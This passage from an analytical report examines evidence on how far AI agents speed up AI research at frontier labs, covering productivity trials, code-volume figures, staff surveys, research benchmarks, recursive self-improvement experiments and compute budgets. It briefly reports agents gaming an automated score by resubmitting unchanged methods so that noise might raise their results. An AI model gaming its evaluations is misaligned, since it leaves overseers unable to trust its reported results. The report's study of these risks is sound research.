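People who expect acceleration can answer that the tools in METR's first trial were more than a year out of date by late 2026, and that the developers who had been slower with AI appeared to be faster with it within months, though nobody can say by how much. They can also point out that AI laboratories differ from the settings in these studies. Lab researchers write a lot of new code for experiments, and He and colleagues found the larger gains in new code. Lab staff can use models that the public does not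 have yet. And a better training method can matter without attracting customers in an app store.

These answers are good reasons not to apply the 19% slowdown to laboratories in late 2026, but they are weaker evidence of a large gain. Laboratories also have big, complicated codebases that their engineers know well, and the company with unlimited AI use still reached only about 1.5 times its earlier output on the cautious estimate. The finding from METR's first trial that has held up best is that experienced developers could be wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

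### The trial nobody has run

A more direct test would randomly assign AI access or computing power to AI researchers and score what their research achieved. No laboratory has published such a test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving some researchers a better model than others, which would avoid much of the trouble METR had because nobody would have to work without AI.

METR's experience suggests that the laboratory should probably also assign whole teams for several weeks, since researchers share code and run many agents at once. It should choose the outcome in advance, such as how much a team's methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given score, and the scorers should not know which tools each team had. Such a trial would be expensive. If each project took one person a month, matching METR's 246 tasks would occupy about 20 researchers for a year. Research results probably also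 vary more than the time it takes to fix a bug, so the trial might need even more observations.

We would learn much more from a trial that varied both AI access and compute than from one that varied only one of them. The rival views of compute imply nearly the same effect from doubling labour today, but different effects when compute is scarce. The table uses the earlier formula with equal weights and assumes that AI doubles a team's effective labour.

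| View of compute | Gain from AI with normal compute | Gain from AI with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| ρ = −0.2 | 1.40 times | 1.29 times |
| ρ = −0.5 | 1.37 times | 1.16 times |
| ρ = −1 | 1.33 times | 1.05 times |

A trial that cut teams' compute would have to cut only the compute for experiments, because the AI agents need chips as well. If teams with better AI kept their full advantage with a tenth of the experiment compute, the skeptics' main objection would be much weaker. If the advantage nearly vanished, it would be hard to see how many more automated researchers could set off an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, unless they also found ways to learn more from each experiment.

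## Surveys, code counts and other figures from inside the laboratories

No laboratory has published a trial like that, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish figures about how their own staff work. Unlike the trials with ordinary programmers, these figures come from the places where a software intelligence explosion would begin. But most count code, agents or working hours, and a large rise in any of those may bring only a small rise in finished research.

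### Code shares and line counts

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark's June 2026 essay for Anthropic, gives this figure, which covers only lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%. These percentages are based on different sets of code, so they are a poor basis for comparing companies. They also can't show how much faster anyone works, because an engineer could let AI write most of the lines and still finish the same amount of work.

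Code per person is a more relevant measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times the old volume, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer used to write, and few engineers can be writing more by hand than before. Anthropic says its tracing has gaps and the remainder includes code that other programs generate, so Claude's true share is probably higher. It also calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

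OpenAI's code per active contributor is several times what it was before 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours*, and the company attached a similar caution to the figure.

Average output per employee can also rise because a company hires different people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) avoided this source of error in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study the company published. They followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools, though employees may adopt tools just when they have more to do. They also found a new limit on output, because even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

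### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. Kwa wanted to know the "serial" researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI is worth as much as having every researcher do everything, including thinking and writing, at twice the speed. The simplest version of the calculation multiplies code and all other work together, each weighted by the share of time it took before AI:

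U = M^β

U is the uplift, M is the multiple of code output, and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median value that people considered reasonable when asked, and assumes that AI does not help with the other half of the job. With M at 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa admits is uncertain. The uplift would be 1.9 if β were 0.3 and 4.3 if it were 0.7.

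Code may not combine with other work as smoothly as this formula assumes, so Kwa repeats the calculation with the formula economists use for labour and compute. Here σ now measures how easily code can replace other research work.

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
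| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with σ, which measures how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers shift their time away from coding, so their code could have grown eightfold only if AI made coding enormously faster. If it is a good replacement, they spend most of their time on coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce the same growth. The stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ cancels almost exactly when code grows about 7.4-fold, which is close to eightfold.

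Kwa doubts that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated only 0.25 for successive stages of software development, although their figure measures something slightly different. Kwa's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Someone who trusts the lower estimate can instead conclude that people at Anthropic now write far more code than is useful.

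Kwa also considers the possibility that AI helps less with high-stakes code. In this version, if AI makes low-stakes code eight times faster to write, it makes high-stakes code only twice as fast to write, and the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

### The dispute within METR

The calculation still treats each new line as equal to an old one. In METR's first trial with developers, people wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure is 1.83, which the post calls sketchy. Dividing by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code and an uplift close to 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's code per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times the old level, although the newer models seem little wordier.

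Some of the extra code is useful but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. People may also write more code because coding has become fun.

Kwa's post opens by warning that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind METR's trials, commented on a draft that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Rush wrote that the real increase would be closer to 2.5 times in that case, and "then the argument falls apart". He also thinks that no single measure can currently show what is going on.

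The table applies Kwa's simplest formula to these assumptions. The last column uses Greenblatt's rough estimate, cited by Kwa, that the pace of research grows with labour to the power 0.55 at fixed compute.

| Assumption about the extra code | Useful code, compared with before AI | Researcher uplift | Pace of research on the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 times |
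| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 times |
| Rush's guesses | about 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 times |

None of the rows reaches a doubling of the pace of research, which would require an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this to reconcile the calculation with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that its acceleration was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling of overall progress.

Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, or higher if AI also helps with work other than code. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% more research productivity per index point is based on an uplift of four. Over the same 16 points, Kwa's 2.5 would give about 6% per point and Rush's guesses about 3%. All three figures are below the 15% that a self-sustaining loop would need.

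### What staff say about their own productivity

The uplift of four came from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because respondents may not have thought hard about the question's wording.

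In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, the answers varied with the wording of the question. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. When METR asked respondents how much faster AI made their tasks, the median answer was three times. METR also asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

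The gap arises because AI changes which tasks people choose. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one kind of error at Anthropic a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Measured by speed, AI saved four years. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

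METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents had in mind the tasks they do now, instead of those they would have done without AI, which would inflate their answers. There are other reasons to expect high answers:

- People have to imagine a month without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether the tools had made them faster or slower.
- Enthusiasts may be likelier to reply. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and it found others through its staff's networks and social media.
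- Extreme answers hold up badly. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated.

METR removed only 3% of the responses for inconsistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong. It advises laboratories to ask about value and to put the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who don't have to judge themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises the same concern and refers Anthropic to METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

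OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

These answers allow a rough estimate. If a team with the agents and 60% of its people would do as well as the full team without them, the agents are worth about two-thirds more staff. In the simple model that multiplies labour by compute, the staff's willingness to give up 30% of compute then implies a weight on compute of about 0.6, near Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds and above the 0.45 in the Greenblatt formula that Kwa cites. The answers imply that the agents make a team's research go only about 1.2 times as fast. The staff were answering hypothetical questions, and may have forgotten that the agents need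 chips too. If they pictured falling back on older agents, the gain over having no AI would be larger. Even so, asking staff what they would give up produced a much smaller figure than the fourfold one.

### How much of the work AI does

Other figures measure the share of research that AI has taken over. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

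Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the field has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

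The index cannot be converted directly into a speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and the rest went no faster, all the work together would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time. In the same month, Anthropic's risk report described its research as significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

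OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify a success rate. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The claim is therefore compatible with researchers still doing much of the steering.

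Google has mostly offered statements rather than measurements. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. He described researchers and models working together on the next models, which is the loosest sense of the term and one few skeptics would dispute. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more of this over the next year.

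### How Naam reads OpenAI's chart

OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents finish real research tasks without help, sorted by how long a person would need.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average covers tasks with very different success rates. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

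Naam uses the chart behind these figures as evidence against fast takeoff forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, after an adjustment in their favour for unclear requests and broken tools. A similar chart that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model gives about nine minutes. METR time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

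Part of the gap arises because METR bases its horizons on how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam grants this difference and also points out that exponential growth quickly closes even a large gap. His argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that the gap is widening.

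OpenAI's published percentages support that claim less. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. A smooth curve through the four figures suggests it grew about fourfold, which is close to the doubling every four months that Anthropic reports for METR's benchmark.

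Both trends could be real. If a fixed share of requests is unclear or runs into a faulty tool, agents will struggle to reach 80% success even on short tasks, however quickly they improve on long ones. Naam's adjustment is meant to allow for this, though its size is uncertain. The 80% level matters most when checking an agent's work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. If a quick test can identify the successes, a laboratory can run several attempts and benefit from a 35% success rate.

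OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated as the models improved, which distorts the agents' success rate. The rate can stay low while ability rises if staff hand over harder work, and it can rise with no change in the models if staff learn which jobs suit the agents.

### What a convincing record would contain

A laboratory could remove that problem by giving every new model the same sample of real tasks under the same rules. Published figures seldom have a fixed definition. OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, and Anthropic's essay gives the baseline for its eightfold code figure as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another.

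People outside the company should also be able to check the records. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could test the R&D Automation Index by rating a random sample of the work Claude rated, without seeing its ratings. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI, and an outside check would partly address that complaint even if the underlying documents stayed private.

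The record should measure output as well as activity, since the two are easily confused. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour, which Fortune (2026) reported as "more than three days of research output". The figure measures running time, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that by October agents were running 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

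OpenAI's measure of results rose far less. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. The periods and versions differ, and work done in October may take months to appear in a released model. But a gain of about a sixth would be surprisingly small if that much extra agent time had turned directly into research.

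For its November report, OpenAI also asked researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. They credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

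These are recollections about two models, and researchers may give a tool too much or too little credit. If the count were repeated for every model and outsiders read the experiment logs, it would come close to the share of technical advances from AI that Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish. If that share stayed near zero while agent time grew another tenfold, it would support Lambert's and Narayanan's view that people remain the bottleneck. A rising share would weaken that view, but the laboratory would still have to show that ideas were arriving faster and that extra chips were not the reason.

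## Tests of AI agents on research tasks

Laboratory records describe work that people and agents did together, so they cannot show what an agent would achieve alone. To find out, several groups have given agents a research problem, left them to work on it and graded the result. A researcher chooses a question worth answering, designs experiments to answer it, and judges what the results mean and when to abandon an approach. An agent that only designs and runs the experiments is still an assistant, even if a very good one. In nearly all of the tests so far, people chose the question, and in most of them a program graded the answer.

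### Tests with a score fixed in advance

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

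Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against treating it as a real-world training speed-up. Comparing models is more useful because they all start from the same code. The comparison shows very fast progress at optimising a program when the goal is fixed and the result is easy to measure.

OpenAI uses a broader set of tests. It revised the set for GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in mid-2026.

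| What the agent has to do | How OpenAI read GPT-5.6 Sol's result |
|---|---|
| Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took its researchers hours to days | Clearly better than GPT-5.5, but many of the hard bugs remain unsolved |
| Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Strong |
| Cut the time one chip needs to train a small language model to a set standard | Much better than GPT-5.5, but no evidence that it could run a frontier-scale training run |
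| Improve small open-source models on one chip in five hours | Better than GPT-5.5, but it often falls back on a narrow set of strategies |
| Solve 72 machine-learning contest problems | More informative than the 2024 version of the test, but closer to its ceiling |

In the small-model test, the best human solution cuts training time by 72%, which makes training 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, and METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI later announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's top level, in cybersecurity, which is a separate category from AI self-improvement.

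OpenAI had to revise its tests partly because models had reached the top of one of them. The same thing happened to CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. That is a real gain, but it doesn't show that models can do AI research without people, because rerunning a study is only one step in research, and someone else has already chosen the question and found the answer. A saturated test also can't distinguish a model that just reaches the top from one that is far better, so it can't show whether each generation adds more than the last, which is the point in dispute.

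### Agents with a problem and a scoreboard

Other tests give agents an open problem but still score the results automatically. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

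In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, read the score and tried again. The score combined several benchmarks so that a method that closed 60% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scored zero. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

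For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents had an advantage over the people, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison. The people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best score would still be about two and a half standard deviations above the average.

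In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But both groups read the same survey of earlier papers, so even the unguided agents were building on human ideas. The agents also tended to settle on the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own corrected answers. This fits Lambert's prediction that similar agents will repeat the same ideas, although the scores kept rising.

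The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method so that noise might raise its score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a laboratory that relied on automatic scores would need to catch every such attempt.

### Questions without a scoreboard

Much research has no numerical score for an AI agent to improve. Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones accepted.

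*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, which it calls shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but was not yet public, and that paper's authors then graded the agent's paper. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

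The test used two papers, one about the "personas" that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data has drifted from what a model was trained to handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. It could read the web, delegate work to sub-agents and get reviews from several AI tools.

The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

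The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But their reviewer only saw bad papers, so it may simply reject everything.

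The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, needing human help only with one bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their co-authors beforehand, and nearly all who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan, a co-author, was skeptical about automation before the study. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model. Stronger models might still do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

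### Whether the improved system is a better improver

None of these tests measures the feedback that an explosion depends on. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best current agent does not necessarily produce the strongest successors. The direct test is to give the old system and the improved one the same starting point and budget, have each try to improve on that starting point, and compare the results. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly requires evidence for a claim of recursive gains that inherited changes make later improvement better.

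Most of the relevant experiments in 2026 changed an agent's scaffolding (also called its harness) but did not change the model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the direct test. It comes from Weco AI, which was studying its own research agent and so had an interest in the outcome. In Weco's system, AIDE², one agent proposes changes to another agent's code. The edited agent then works on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and the system keeps the change only if the agent's score on hidden data improves.

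In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had built over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting that was unlike any of the original tasks.

This shows that an automated loop can find useful changes and that they carry over to new tasks. But the same human-built agent proposed every change. The changes improved the agent it was editing but did not improve its own ability to edit, so the rising scores cannot show that earlier improvements helped the loop find later ones.

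Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the run and had two editors, that same agent and the human-built one, each try to improve it further in three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the self-improved editor and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved editor got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each editor had only three runs and the results varied a lot between them. If the faster start is real, the self-improved editor found much the same gains sooner and then ran out of them, which would look more like a temporary speedup than self-sustaining acceleration.

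*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Its agents can rewrite both the procedure that solves tasks and the procedure that produces new agents. The system learned to keep a lasting memory and to track its own performance. When Zhang and colleagues moved agents that had improved on paper reviewing and robotics to grading mathematics, nearly all of the benefit came from the improved procedure for making agents. This is evidence that the system got better at improving agents. However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately started from a very simple agent, which left a lot of room for improvement, while Srikanth and colleagues compared theirs with a strong human-built one. Zhang and colleagues also kept the underlying models and the tasks fixed, and say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

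In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent that writes instructions for other tasks found that it had been accepting changes that only matched the previous version's score. It rewrote its own selection rule, and its score for improving instructions rose from 0.55 to 0.83. Two further attempts brought no improvement, and the process ended.

A few groups have begun letting systems change the model as well as the harness. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of the year's papers, a method called Self-Rewriting let a mid-sized model edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and improved for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

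Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Nobody tested whether either new model was better at building models.

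Repeating the ignition test with enough runs to settle it would be expensive, because every proposed change needs checking. *The RSI Tax* (2026) divides the cost of self-improvement into verifying changes, exploring for ideas and writing them down. Huxiu reports that verification made up 75% to 94% of the total. If so, making exploration and writing free would cut the cost of each round by only 6% to 25%. That supports the skeptics' view that tests, which need chips, are the scarce input.

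But there may be ways to test less. Huxiu also describes ELITE, a coding agent that combines the useful parts of several rewrites without scoring each of them on tasks. It raised its result on a software benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that scored every candidate reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took about 9 and 3 times as long, respectively.

### Why poor judgement might not prevent a large speed-up

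Agents that are bad at choosing research directions could still speed up research a great deal if people kept making those choices. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this. If people spend all their time on the small part of research that involves setting direction, each of them can steer far more of it.

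If choosing and judging take a share *s* of researchers' time today and agents do everything else without any human time, Amdahl's law limits uplift to 1/*s*. The last column again uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

| Share of time spent choosing and judging | Highest possible uplift | Pace of research on the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 5.2 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.5 times |
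| 25% | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |

Anthropic estimates that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow research to go more than three times as fast on the same chips. That may be too optimistic, because people also have to judge the agents' results. Both graders in the shadow evaluations found the agents' papers very hard to follow, and grading them took days. If people need that long for every result, the human share of the work will rise as agents produce more. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much is improvement against a clear measure.

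Whatever the share is, it sets a ceiling, which would rise only if agents took over more of the choosing and judging.

There is some evidence that AI agents are getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged which choice was better. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

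Agents that take over the judging could also make mistakes that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many vague tasks where people and agents could miss the same errors and become falsely confident. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get in capabilities research. If that is right, automated research could speed up AI capabilities well before anyone could trust agents to judge whether the resulting systems are safe.

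## How laboratories divide compute among experiments, training and inference

A laboratory divides its chips among experiments, final training runs, customers and its own research agents. This division shows how much computing power research already uses, and so how much more the laboratory could move to it. It may also show whether AI labour can replace experiments, because a laboratory's budget should shift in a predictable direction as that labour gets cheaper.

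### What the companies have disclosed

The best-known figures are for OpenAI in 2024, when most of the company's compute went to experiments, Epoch AI concluded from press reports. Longterm Wiki's summary of the estimate gives a total of about $7 billion: $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs behind released models at 9.6% of the research and development figure.

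Denain and Wu then repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both had to publish what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went to final runs from the models each company released during a one-year period, starting one quarter after the spending began.

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* takes the total compute cost and the cost of serving paying customers from the prospectus. It then estimates the most that free access to Claude could have cost, and treats the remainder of the total as training, research and internal use.

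| Company and period | All compute | Research, including training | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of research | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7bn | about $5bn | about $2bn | 9.6% | Estimate from press reports |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | not given | $216m | not given | 12.3% | Research from the listing documents, final runs estimated |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | not given | $141m | not given | 22.6% | Research from the listing documents, final runs estimated |
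| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33bn | at least $1.20bn | $1.02bn, plus up to $0.12bn for free users | not given | Total and paid serving from the prospectus, the rest estimated |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about $6.8bn | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | not given | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | at least $5.93bn | $2.38bn, plus up to $0.64bn for free users | not given | Total and paid serving from the prospectus, the rest estimated |
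| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50bn | not given | not given | not given | Company commitment |

Companies are legally responsible for the figures in their listing documents. An American prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but half-year figures are usually unaudited. The final-run shares and the exact research share at Anthropic do not come from companies.

The prospectus also provides a check on the press reports. Epoch AI based its 2025 figures for Anthropic on reporting by The Information, which said the company spent $4.1 billion training its models. Epoch took that figure to cover all research compute and derived the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported profit margin. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that year. Epoch's two figures add up to $6.8 billion, within about 7% of that total, though the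 split between them could still be wrong.

OpenAI has no public prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's costs totaled $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Payments to a cloud company do not show how the compute was divided among experiments, training and inference. Neither does the roughly $50 billion that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

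### One budget, line by line

The 2024 estimate for OpenAI is the only one that covers every level of the budget.

| Use | Amount | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $7.0bn | 100% |
| Inference for customers | $2.0bn | 29% |
| Research and development | $5.0bn | 71% |
| Final training runs, at 9.6% of research | $0.48bn | 7% |
| Everything else in research | $4.52bn | 65% |

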